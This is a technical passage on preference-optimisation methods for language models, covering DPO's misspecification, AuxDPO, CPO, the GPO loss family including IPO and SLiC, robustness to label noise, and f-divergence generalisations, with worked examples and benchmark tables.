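The derivation of π* allows any probability distribution over responses. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so raising the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others in ways the developer does not choose. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study how DPO behaves under this limitation. An estimator is misspecified when none of the models it can produce is the true one.

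They show that minimising the expected DPO loss is equivalent to minimising

Σ n(y, y′) KL(p(y, y′)‖p_π(y, y′)),

where the sum runs over pairs of responses. Here n is the number of times the dataset compares the pair, p is the raters' probability of preferring y to y′, and p_π is the probability that the implicit rewards predict. (These divergences compare distributions over two outcomes of a comparison, not policies.) If the policy can match every preference probability, all the terms are zero and the counts do not matter. If it cannot, the counts determine which errors it makes.

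Their example has three responses with rewards 3, 2 and 1, and a reference policy that produces each with probability 1/3. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the best, middle and worst responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Increasing θ therefore makes the middle response more likely and the best response less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and worst responses. The log-odds that the middle response is preferred to the worst are 1, so at β = 1 DPO sets θ close to 1.

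| Policy at β = 1 | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO, as other comparisons become negligible | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| RLHF optimum within the same family | 0.664 | 0.091 | 0.245 | 2.42 |

DPO makes the best response the least likely and lowers expected reward, even though the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited. This happens despite full coverage, since the reference policy produces every response and the dataset contains every kind of pair. If most comparisons had been between the best and middle responses, θ would have been close to −0.5 and DPO would have improved the policy.

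Gopalan and colleagues prove their general results for large β, where the policy stays near the reference. Their comparison favours RLHF in one respect, because they assume it has learned the true reward, while a real reward model is also a neural network of limited capacity. And a policy with one parameter is much simpler than a language model. A large model can probably fit its training pairs quite closely, in which case the misspecification would mainly affect how it generalises.

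Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ for each response in the dataset, so the loss becomes −log σ(βρ + δ_w − δ_l). These numbers account for differences in reward that the policy cannot represent. Without a constraint, they could fit all the labels and leave the policy nothing to learn, so a penalty restricts them to changes in reward that, to a first approximation near the reference policy, would not move the RLHF optimum.

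Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The gains are large, but they do not establish that AuxDPO works for the reason given, because its separate adjustment for each response could also help by absorbing noisy labels.

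### Must the RLHF optimum rank the winner first?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, add another condition. They argue that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum gives the winner a higher probability than the loser for every pair in the dataset. Whether it does depends on the reference policy, because

log(π*(y_w)/π*(y_l)) = log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) + (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β.

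Suppose the reference policy makes the loser 20 times as likely as the winner, and the winner's reward is higher by β. The optimal policy multiplies the winner's odds by e, so the loser is still 20/e, or about 7.4, times as likely, and the condition fails. But the margin is log 20 − log(20/e) = 1, and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives σ(β), the correct preference probability. DPO's derivation depends on how far the odds have moved from the reference policy, not on which response is more likely.

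The running example also violates the condition. Raters prefer C to B, but at β = 1 the target policy produces B more often than C. The target policy still minimises the expected DPO loss because it reproduces all three preference probabilities.

The proof that the condition is necessary mishandles the labels. Yang and colleagues start from π*, raise the winner's odds slightly and show that the DPO loss falls, but they count only labels in which the same response wins. For C against B, increasing the margin from 1 to 1.5 reduces the loss on labels for C from 0.313 to 0.201. But 26.9% of the labels favour B, and with those included the average loss rises from 0.582 to 0.605. The calculation also doesn't depend on the supposed violation, so it would give the same result if the optimum ranked the winner first.

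The theorem therefore fails in both directions, since DPO has no finite optimum under one-way labels even when the condition holds, and π* minimises the loss under Bradley–Terry labels even when the condition fails. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the algebraic substitution is valid whichever response π* favours, although they call the condition essential to the derivation in the main text. They then argue that the objectives differ because DPO keeps pushing the winner's odds towards infinity, but one-way labels cause this whether the reference policy is good or bad.

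### Weak reference policies

The paper's evidence about weak reference policies is more useful than its theorem. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues estimate that the RLHF optimum would rank the losing response first in 45.5% of the pairs in a version of UltraFeedback. Under the reference policy, the log-probability difference between the winning and losing responses has a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, while the reward shifts it by only 0.2 nats on average.

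That percentage should be read with caution. A shift of 0.2 at β = 0.1 means an average reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would then choose the winner 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores are probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. Much of the 46.7 nats may also reflect length, since every extra token lowers a response's probability. Still, even an average reward difference of 1 would shift the log-odds by only 10 nats, so many pairs would probably remain in the wrong order.

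Yang and colleagues also worry that DPO can get stuck at a policy that has improved on the reference but still favours the loser, because the gradient weakens as the margin grows. The effect is minor for moderate pairs. In the 20-to-1 example at β = 0.1, the gradient weight falls only from 0.5 to 0.43 by the time the responses are equally likely. The effect is serious for extreme pairs, such as one that starts 46.7 nats apart, where the weight falls to 0.009 by the same point.

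To test weak references directly, they fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from part of the dataset, then ran preference training on the remaining pairs. They compared DPO with their own remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses against a baseline model's. The last two columns give length-adjusted win rates.

| Share of data used to weaken the reference | Pairs failing the condition | DPO | CPO |
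|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23% | 27.60% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48% | 27.35% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98% | 24.34% |

CPO recovers much better from a bad start. But the experiment has no RLHF arm, so it cannot show that RLHF would have avoided the problem. The formula for π* gives reason to doubt that it would have, since the RLHF optimum also depends on the reference policy's odds.

Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF can end with a policy that favours the loser. They defend this outcome as the best trade-off for the stated objective, and say developers can diagnose it and correct it by changing β or improving the reward model. DPO, they say, can fail without any sign in the loss curve. They are right that the loss can fall while the loser stays more probable, but DPO also has a β to adjust, and developers can check which response is more probable from log-probabilities they already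 compute. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that every method derived from the KL-penalised objective is tied to its reference policy.

CPO adds a bonus to the RLHF objective, γ times the average of log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), which directly rewards ranking winners first. The resulting loss is

−log σ(βρ − m), where m = γ(1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)).

In the exact derivation, m depends on the optimal policy's probabilities, but CPO uses the reference policy's instead. Subtracting m is equivalent to adding m to the reward difference. In the 20-to-1 example, the winner becomes more likely than the loser once m exceeds about 2β. CPO therefore has a different target from RLHF, rather than correcting a faulty derivation of the same target.

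The formula for m cannot apply literally to long responses. For a 200-token response with an average probability of 0.5 per token, 1/π_ref is about 10^60. The experiments used γ = 0.25, so they presumably rescaled the probabilities.

Starting from the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO scored 26.57% on AlpacaEval 2 after adjustment for length, against 25.09% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it scored 32.6% against 28.9%, with 90% confidence intervals that narrowly avoid overlapping. A simpler fix, which treats the reference policy as neutral wherever it favours the loser, did worse than CPO in a separate evaluation, scoring 23.86% against 33.97%. CPO's advantage over DPO is therefore modest with an ordinary reference, though it is large when the reference has been deliberately damaged. The advantage may also be somewhat overstated, because γ = 0.25 was the best of seven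 values on AlpacaEval 2. Yang and colleagues also propose a stricter variant that imposes the ranking as a hard constraint, but they have not tested it.

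## The loss function on pairs: DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family

DPO fits implicit rewards to the raters' choices by logistic regression, one of many ways to train a binary classifier. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that other classification losses can replace the logistic loss. Their family of losses, GPO, includes identity preference optimisation (IPO) and a version of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), two methods that other researchers had derived separately.

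### Preference learning as classification

A binary classifier gives each example a score and predicts the class from the score's sign. With preference data, the example is a pair of responses and the score is the difference between their rewards. The prediction is correct if the rater chose the response with the higher reward. A plain count of errors has no useful gradient, so classifiers usually minimise a smoother function ℓ of the score. Replacing the reward difference with βρ, as DPO does, gives the general loss

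L(π) = E[ℓ(βρ)].

Tang and colleagues list six choices of ℓ. Three correspond to existing methods, and three gave new ones.

| Loss | ℓ(t), where t = βρ | Preference method |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−t)) | DPO |
| Squared | (t − 1)² | IPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | SLiC |
| Exponential | e^(−t) | new |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − t)² | new |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^t)² | new |

They describe all six as convex, but the Savage loss is not convex for t below −log 2, about −0.69.

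The main condition on ℓ is that ℓ′(0) is negative, so that a small increase in the margin from zero reduces the loss. For a smooth convex ℓ, this guarantees that with unlimited data the best score for each pair has the same sign as the majority's preference. The guarantee assumes that the classifier can score every pair independently, which it can't do when the scores are differences between rewards. Suppose raters prefer response 1 to response 2 in 51% of comparisons, response 1 to response 3 also in 51%, and response 2 to response 3 in 99%. Response 1 wins every majority vote, but if the dataset compares all pairs equally often, the logistic and squared losses both give response 2 the highest reward because it wins more comparisons in total.

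*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that seems to rule this out, namely that a suitable classification loss ranks all responses correctly whenever the majority votes follow a true ranking. But the proof requires reward differences that attain the ideal score for every pair, which is impossible in the example.

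By GPO's equivalence theorem, the policy that minimises E[ℓ(βρ)] is the RLHF optimum for the reward function that minimises the same ℓ on reward differences. As in DPO's derivation, implicit rewards can represent any reward function up to a constant, so searching over policies is the same as searching over rewards. The theorem requires an unrestricted policy and a loss that has a minimum. DPO, IPO and SLiC are still not equivalent to one another, because each fits a different reward to the same labels.

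### What each loss learns from mixed labels

If raters choose the first response in a pair with probability p, the expected loss on that pair is pℓ(t) + (1 − p)ℓ(−t), where t = βρ. The table gives the value of t that minimises this loss for each choice of ℓ.

| Loss | p = 0.731 | p = 0.881 | p = 0.999 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Savage | 1 | 2 | 6.91 | no limit |
| Exponential | 0.5 | 1 | 3.45 | no limit |
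| Squared | 0.462 | 0.762 | 0.998 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | 0.462 | 0.762 | 0.998 | 1 or more |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

The logistic and Savage losses recover the raters' log-odds, and the exponential loss recovers half that value. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the exponential loss therefore has the same optimum as DPO with β doubled. The squared loss gives 2p − 1, where p is the probability that raters prefer one response to the other, so its value cannot exceed one.

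The hinge loss can rank two responses, but it gives the same margin whether 51% or 99% of raters preferred the winner. Nishimori and colleagues therefore classify it among the losses from which the preference probability cannot be recovered.

### IPO without the Bradley–Terry model

IPO came before GPO, and its authors reached the squared loss by another route. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from preference probabilities instead of rewards. Let μ be the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. Their objective is to maximise

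E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − τ KL(π‖π_ref),

where y comes from π, y′ comes from μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds function and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the first term is the expected reward minus a constant, and the objective is that of RLHF.

Azar and colleagues object to the log-odds because they grow without limit. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.33% increases the log-odds as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. IPO instead sets Ψ to the identity function, so a response's reward is its win rate w(y), the probability that it beats a random response from μ. The win rate is defined whether or not a hidden reward explains the preferences, so the derivation doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model.

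The formula for the target policy then gives, for any two responses,

log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π*(y′)/π_ref(y′)) = (w(y) − w(y′))/τ.

IPO fits this equation by least squares. The win rates are unknown, so IPO replaces w(y) − w(y′) with a single label, 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. The label is a poor substitute for an individual pair. In the running example, with μ equal to π_ref, the average label for C against B is 0.731, while their win rates differ by 0.182. The errors cancel when averaged over all pairs, because the left-hand side is a term for y minus the same term for y′, and both responses are drawn independently from μ.

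Each recorded comparison enters the loss twice, once with the winner first, where the target for the margin is 1/τ, and once with the loser first, where the target is zero. Adding the two squared errors and dropping a constant leaves a multiple of (ρ − 1/(2τ))². If β = 2τ, this is proportional to the GPO form (βρ − 1)².

Papers differ on this factor of two. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), for example, writes the target margin as 1/(2β), while GPO uses 1/β. The same β can therefore give different amounts of regularisation in different papers.

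In the running example, with the same raters, reference policy and β = 1, IPO's optimum is (0.464, 0.362, 0.174) and DPO's is (0.279, 0.379, 0.343). IPO stays closer to the reference because win rates lie between 0 and 1, while the Bradley–Terry rewards range from 0 to 2.

IPO's optimum also depends on μ, because a response's win rate depends on its opponents. DPO's optimum does not depend on μ if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the data cover every response. When the model fails, DPO's optimum depends on the sampling too, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that this optimum generally has no closed form, whereas IPO's does. IPO's derivation relies on the restrictive assumption that the two responses are independent draws from one distribution. If developers pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, the errors may not cancel and the fitted rewards may not be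 win rates.

Azar and colleagues compare IPO and DPO on four responses whose preferences contain a cycle. The fourth response beats each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beats the second 99% of the time. They report that at τ = 0.1 IPO favours the fourth response and DPO favours the first, and they attribute DPO's choice to the 99% result. But if all pairs are equally common, minimising the DPO loss ranks responses by their average win rates, which are 0.498, 0.378, 0.438 and 0.688. DPO should therefore also favour the fourth response, so the reported result probably comes from the sampling or from incomplete training.

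### When one response always wins

The stronger case for IPO concerns unanimous labels. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and raters always choose the first. DPO's loss is then log(1 + e^(−βρ)), which is 0.693 at βρ = 0, 0.313 at βρ = 1 and 0.007 at βρ = 5. The loss keeps falling as ρ increases, so no finite margin minimises it. The first response's probability therefore approaches one for any value of β, though more slowly when β is larger.

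IPO's loss is zero at ρ = 1/β and rises beyond it. At β = 1, the winner's odds stop at e to 1, a probability of σ(1) = 0.731. The probability is 0.525 at β = 10 and 0.99995 at β = 0.1. So β still controls the distance from the reference policy, even though the raters were unanimous.

Unanimity is common in small samples. If 80% of raters prefer one response, three raters picked at random will all agree 52% of the time. With a single label per pair, every pair is unanimous. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, point out that some public datasets have this form, and that DPO's minimisers then do not depend on the reference policy for any β. IPO's minimisers still depend on it. In practice, a policy trained with DPO retains much of the reference policy because developers stop training long before the margins become very large.

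RLHF with a separate reward model would have the same problem if the reward model fitted unanimous labels perfectly, since the rewards would be infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice regularisation keeps the reward model from fitting so closely, and that this underfitting protects the policy. DPO loses that protection because it has no separate reward model.

They tested the argument on three responses with a uniform reference policy and one recorded comparison per pair, in which response 1 beat 2 and 3, and 2 beat 3. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on response 1 at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to uniform when τ was large. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with all six losses at β = 1. Only the logistic, exponential and Savage losses converged on response 1. The squared loss has its exact minimum at probabilities (0.563,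 0.289, 0.148). With the hinge or truncated quadratic loss, gradient descent from the uniform policy stops near (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), where both adjacent pairs reach a margin of 1.

Tang and colleagues attribute these results to the tail of ℓ, its behaviour at large positive margins. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep falling, but their gradients vanish. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses become flat, so a pair stops contributing once βρ reaches 1. Only the squared loss rises again, which reduces margins that are too large. For a policy with a separate parameter for each response, flat and rising tails have similar effects. But a language model shares parameters across all pairs, so training on one pair can increase the margin of another that has already passed 1/β, and a flat loss does not reverse that increase.

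### The hinge loss and the original SLiC

GPO's hinge loss on βρ is a later interpretation of SLiC and differs from the method first published in 2023. According to *AMaPO* (2025), the original method applies a ranking loss with margin δ directly to the log-probabilities and adds a supervised term to keep the model from degenerating. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out this term.

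The choice of margin matters when the reference policy favours the loser. If the loser is 20 times as likely as the winner under the reference policy, as in the earlier example, the GPO version of the loss at β = 1 falls to zero while the loser is still 7.4 times as likely. A hinge on raw log-probabilities with δ = 1 falls to zero only when the winner is 2.7 times as likely as the loser. The family therefore includes SLiC's loss function but not the complete method.

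With either margin, the loss has no gradient for pairs that already meet it, so training relies on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by too small a margin. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), which estimates how much each training pair contributes to performance on validation pairs, assigns pairs that meet the margin an influence of exactly zero.

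### Regularisation near the reference policy

Training starts at π = π_ref, where every margin is zero. For small βρ, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

E[ℓ(βρ)] ≈ ℓ(0) + ℓ′(0) β E[ρ] + ½ ℓ″(0) β² E[ρ²].

Since ℓ′(0) is negative, the second term rewards larger margins. The third is a penalty on squared margins, which restrains movement away from the reference policy. Completing the square turns the sum into IPO's loss with β replaced by

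β′ = |ℓ″(0)/ℓ′(0)| β.

For the logistic loss, ℓ′(0) = −1/2 and ℓ″(0) = 1/4, so the ratio ℓ″(0)/|ℓ′(0)| is 1/2. The ratio is also 1/2 for the Savage loss, and 1 for the squared, exponential and truncated quadratic losses. Near the reference policy, DPO at β = 1 should therefore behave like IPO at β = 0.5. The hinge loss has ℓ″(0) = 0, so it has no penalty near the reference policy, and only the corner at βρ = 1 restrains it.

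Tang and colleagues describe the approximation as valid while the policy stays close to the reference. More precisely, βρ must be small. Increasing β doesn't reduce βρ at the optimum, because the optimal ρ shrinks in proportion. The optimal βρ depends on how divided the raters are. When they prefer the winner 55% of the time, DPO's optimal βρ is 0.20, and IPO with half the β gives practically the same margin. At 88%, DPO's value is 2 and the matched IPO value is 1.52. At 99%, the values are 4.60 and 1.96. In the running example, the matched IPO policy is (0.327, 0.398, 0.275), which is similar to DPO's (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) but gives C less probability.

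### Stored responses and the KL penalty

The penalty in this expansion averages ½ρ² over pairs from the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF averages over the policy's own responses. Its gradient is

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y)], with y drawn from π.

If both responses in each pair were sampled independently from the current policy, the gradient of ½ρ², averaged over those pairs, would be exactly twice the KL gradient. (Tang and colleagues state that the two gradients are equal because their derivation contains a stray factor of one half, but β can absorb the difference.) This relation fails for stored pairs because the penalty measures changes only where the dataset has responses.

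In the running example, suppose the dataset compares only A with B, and the policy moves from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The probabilities of A and B fall by the same proportion, so their margin and the penalty are both zero, even though the KL divergence is 0.311. A later section covers what happens to responses that the data omit.

Tang and colleagues show that gradient descent on the squared penalty can stop far from the reference policy, even though the penalty is zero there. They made the reference a mixture of three bell curves centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and drew the data from three narrower curves at random positions. The policy was the reference shifted sideways by a distance c. Both the KL divergence and the squared penalty are zero at c = 0, but the squared penalty also has local minima at other values of c, some far from zero. Gradient descent that starts near one of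 these distant minima would settle there and leave a large KL divergence.

Constructing such a case took at most five random attempts. The relevance of these cases to language models is less clear, because preference training starts at c = 0 rather than far from it, and the two measures rise together near that point. The example shows that two penalties with the same global minimum can disagree elsewhere, which weakens arguments for offline losses that consider only the global optimum.

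Tang and colleagues trained T5 models to summarise text and recorded both the offline squared penalty and the KL divergence from the reference during training. The two were well correlated when β was large, but the correlation weakened in the runs with a small β, where the squared penalty grew quickly and the models moved furthest from the reference.

They also claim that KL varied by an order of magnitude more than the squared penalty, and suggest that this could destabilise training. But in the ranges they print, both varied by a factor of 100, KL from 10^(−0.5) to 10^(1.5) and the penalty from 10^(−1.5) to 10^(0.5). KL was about ten times as large as the penalty throughout. For pairs from the policy itself, the penalty would be about twice the KL when the policy is close to the reference, so the gap suggests that the policy had changed much more on its own responses than on the stored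 ones.

### The 2024 summarisation experiments

Tang and colleagues then compared the six losses in a controlled setting. An 11-billion-parameter preference model acted as the true judge and relabelled the whole summarisation dataset. They trained much smaller policies on these labels for 20,000 steps at many values of β, and measured how often the judge preferred each policy's summaries to those of a fixed opponent. (The paper gives the size of its T5 policies as 700 million parameters in one place and 110 million in another.)

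For every loss, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The trade-off curves were similar, peaking at about the same win rate and KL divergence. The exponential loss looked slightly better, though Tang and colleagues caution that the difference may not be statistically significant.

The losses differed more in the β they needed. The squared and truncated quadratic losses performed best near β = 1, and most of the others near β = 10. At large β, the two quadratic losses also kept KL lower than the rest, with the hinge loss in between. This fits the tail-based explanation for the squared loss. The ratio |ℓ″(0)/ℓ′(0)| predicts the grouping less well, because it places the exponential loss with the squared loss, whereas in the experiment the exponential loss behaved more like the logistic and Savage losses. But the ratios differ only by a factor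 of two, which would be hard to detect when the tested values of β run from 0.01 to 100.

The best values of β are also less certain than this comparison implies. For the logistic loss, Tang and colleagues name a β of about 1 as the best overall across training. In a second experiment, they used the original human labels, and Google's PaLM-2 judged 2,000 summaries against those of the supervised model. All six losses then did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and performed about equally at β = 0.1. The losses therefore had similar peak performance in both experiments, but the tenfold difference in the best β did not recur in the second.

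### Later tests

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on summarising Reddit posts. The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, seven values of β, and GPT-4 as the judge. With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell. In runs with weak regularisation, it usually peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined while KL kept growing.

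IPO deteriorated less than the others and ended at a lower KL for the same β. At 6.9 billion parameters it hardly deteriorated. SLiC behaved like DPO, which does not fit well with the theory that the tail of ℓ determines the strength of regularisation, since the hinge loss should have stopped increasing margins beyond 1/β. One possible reason is that its flat tail does not reduce margins that grow as a side effect of training on other pairs. Another is that many pairs never reach a margin of 1/β, which is 20 nats at β = 0.05.

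The same study found almost no relation between a policy's win rate and either its loss or the accuracy of its implicit rewards. IPO showed a weak relation between accuracy and win rate, but it disappeared among models of the same size. Training with a given loss can therefore produce an excellent classifier of preference pairs that is still a poor policy, and low validation loss is not a good reason to choose one checkpoint over another.

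Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, searched for better losses automatically. GPT-4 proposed about 100 functions, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each and scored it on MT-Bench, a multi-turn conversation test marked out of 10. DPO scored 7.888 and SLiC 7.881. The best new loss scored 7.978, which is 0.090 above DPO. That gain is only slightly larger than the 0.078 gap between the researchers' DPO model and an existing public DPO model, which scored 7.810. On the separate AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the new loss had a length-adjusted win rate of 11.4%, below DPO's 12.8%.

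The loss that Lu and colleagues recommend, DiscoPOP, did better there, at 14.8%, though the public DPO model reached 14.7%. On summaries, DPO was slightly ahead, and SLiC was far behind, with a length-adjusted win rate of 63.4% against DPO's 82.8%. The search used the same training settings for every loss, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed β suits some losses better than others.

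DiscoPOP blends two losses from the table:

ℓ(t) = (1 − σ(t/0.05)) log(1 + e^(−t)) + σ(t/0.05) e^(−t).

This loss is not convex, and it violates the condition on ℓ′(0). Its slope at zero is about +0.78, so the first training step reduces the winner's relative probability. The loss has a local minimum near t = −0.12 and falls again only beyond about t = 0.07. At β = 0.05, these points correspond to margins of −2.4 and 1.4 nats, and ordinary variation between batches can probably carry a pair across that gap. At β = 0.01, the margins are −12 and 7 nats, and Lu and colleagues found that a model meant to write positive film reviews became stuck writing negative ones. A loss can therefore work without meeting the condition, but its success then depends on β.

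Nishimori and colleagues also gave up convexity, but to cope with wrong labels. They use losses for which ℓ(t) + ℓ(−t) is constant, such as the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^t). If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped at random, the expected loss becomes 1 − 2ε times the clean loss plus a constant, so the minimiser doesn't change as long as ε is below one half. The logistic loss lacks this property, and its fitted log-odds shrink as noise increases.

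They trained Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses against reference responses.

| Share of labels flipped | DPO win rate | Sigmoid loss win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 58.3% | 63.5% |
| 30% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| 40% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

This is good evidence that the sigmoid loss tolerates random errors, which are simpler than the systematic errors of real raters. It also did better with no added noise, perhaps because the original labels already contained mistakes. The result is surprising from the viewpoint of regularisation because, for any majority above 50%, the sigmoid loss falls as the margin grows, so it has no finite optimum even when raters disagree. Its success after a single pass through the data shows that we may learn little from the theoretical optimum about a policy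 whose training stops well before reaching it.

### A limit on the whole family

When a reference policy is already ideal for some prompts and poor for others, no choice of ℓ lets these losses improve the policy on the latter without making it worse on the former. Hu and colleagues prove this, under mild assumptions, for a wider family of losses that includes GPO.

This is because the margin in the loss is zero when π = π_ref, however good the reference policy is. Suppose the ideal policy in the running example produces responses in proportion to the raters' odds, with probabilities (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), and the reference policy already does so. DPO at β = 1 multiplies the reference odds by the raters' odds again, which changes the policy to (0.016, 0.117, 0.867). Reducing β moves the policy further from the ideal, and in the limit as β → 0 it always answers C.

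RLHF does the same, because its target policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward. The theorem is therefore better understood as a criticism of the shared objective than of offline training. The strength of that criticism also depends on whether the policy should match the raters' odds. Matching them makes sense if the raters disagree because their tastes differ, but if the minority votes are mistakes, a policy that answers C more often is an improvement.

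Hu and colleagues propose losses outside the family. One fits the odds π(y_w)/π(y_l) directly to the labels and adds a separate forward KL penalty toward the reference policy, so the labels alone determine the optimum when the penalty is weak. In their tests with Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 preferred this method's responses over the dataset's chosen responses more often than it preferred those of DPO or IPO. Their theorem also covers losses that replace the logarithm in ρ with another increasing function, as happens when a different divergence replaces the KL penalty.

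## Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence

The logarithm in DPO's margin comes from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. A different penalty replaces the logarithm with another function of π/π_ref, and the same rewards then lead to a different target policy. The penalties differ most in how much they increase when the policy makes a rare response many times more probable, and learned rewards are also least reliable for rare responses.

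### From f-divergences to f-DPO

An f-divergence compares two distributions through their ratio. For a policy and its reference,

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) f(u(y)), where u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y).

The generator f is normally a convex function with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is never negative. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, and the χ² divergence averages the squared relative change in probability.

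Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derived a DPO-style loss, f-DPO, for many of these penalties. They maximise expected reward minus βD_f, subject to the probabilities adding up to one and none being negative. The first constraint brings in a multiplier λ, as in the derivation of π*. If every response has positive probability at the optimum, the second constraint has no effect, and setting the derivative to zero gives

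r(y) = β f′(u(y)) + λ.

Since λ is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels from the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is then

L(π) = −E[log σ(βf′(u_w) − βf′(u_l))],

where u_w and u_l are the ratios for the winner and the loser. For the reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, the ones cancel, and the loss is DPO's.

Solving for u gives the target policy. In the table, t stands for (r(y) − λ)/β.

| Penalty | f(u) | f′(u) | π*(y)/π_ref(y) |
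|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | e^(t − 1) |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −1/t |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | e^t/(2 − e^t) |
| χ² | ½(u − 1)² | u − 1 | 1 + t, or 0 if that is negative |

The Jensen–Shannon generator gives twice the usual divergence, and some papers omit the factor of ½ from χ². λ comes out of the formula as a factor 1/Z only for the reverse KL. *Beyond Reverse KL* first gives a formula with 1/Z in front for every f in its main text, but the correct version is in its appendix, with λ inside the inverse of f′. For the other penalties, developers would have to find λ numerically, but computing the loss does not require it.

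### When the substitution works

The derivation assumed that the optimum gives every response some probability. Wang and colleagues guarantee this by requiring f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) found that if f is smooth away from zero and f′ has a limit, finite or infinite, at zero, the substitution works if and only if f′(u) goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero.

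Suppose a policy never gives some response, and we move a small probability ε to it from another response. The expected reward and the other response's penalty change by at most a fixed multiple of ε. If the slope of f at zero is infinitely steep, the penalty on the previously unused response falls by more than any fixed multiple of ε, so the move improves the objective and the original policy was not optimal. If the slope is finite, a large enough reward for one response makes it optimal to put all the probability there, and the equation for r(y) then fails for the others.

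Both KL divergences and the Jensen–Shannon divergence meet the condition. The χ² penalty does not, because its slope at zero is −1. In the running example the average reward under π_ref is 0.5, so the χ² optimum has ratios 1 + (r − 0.5)/β as long as these are all positive. At β = 1 they are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the substitution works. At β = 0.5 the ratio for A reaches zero. At β = 0.25 the optimum is (0, 0.45, 0.55), and βf′ differs by only 0.375 between B and A, although their rewards differ by 1. The substituted loss would then give B a 59% chance of beating A under this policy, when the true figure is 73%, so minimising the loss would lead away from the optimum.

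The argument only compares slopes, so f need not be convex. Pipano and colleagues use this freedom in SquaredPO, which the next section discusses. But convexity guarantees that any policy whose slopes match the rewards is optimal for those rewards. For a nonconvex f, such a policy may be only a local optimum or not an optimum at all, so fitting the loss perfectly does not guarantee a solution to the regularised problem.

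### The running example under different penalties

The example now has several target policies for the same rewards and reference policy. Entropy, in nats, measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and its maximum for three responses is 1.10. The last two rows use the sum of the χ² and reverse KL penalties, as does χPO, described below.

| Penalty | β | π* (A, B, C) | Expected reward | Entropy |
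|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) | 1.064 | 1.09 |
| Forward KL | 1 | (0.272, 0.248, 0.480) | 1.208 | 1.05 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1 | (0.082, 0.145, 0.773) | 1.692 | 0.68 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2 | (0.258, 0.295, 0.447) | 1.189 | 1.07 |
| χ² | 1 | (0.300, 0.450, 0.250) | 0.950 | 1.07 |
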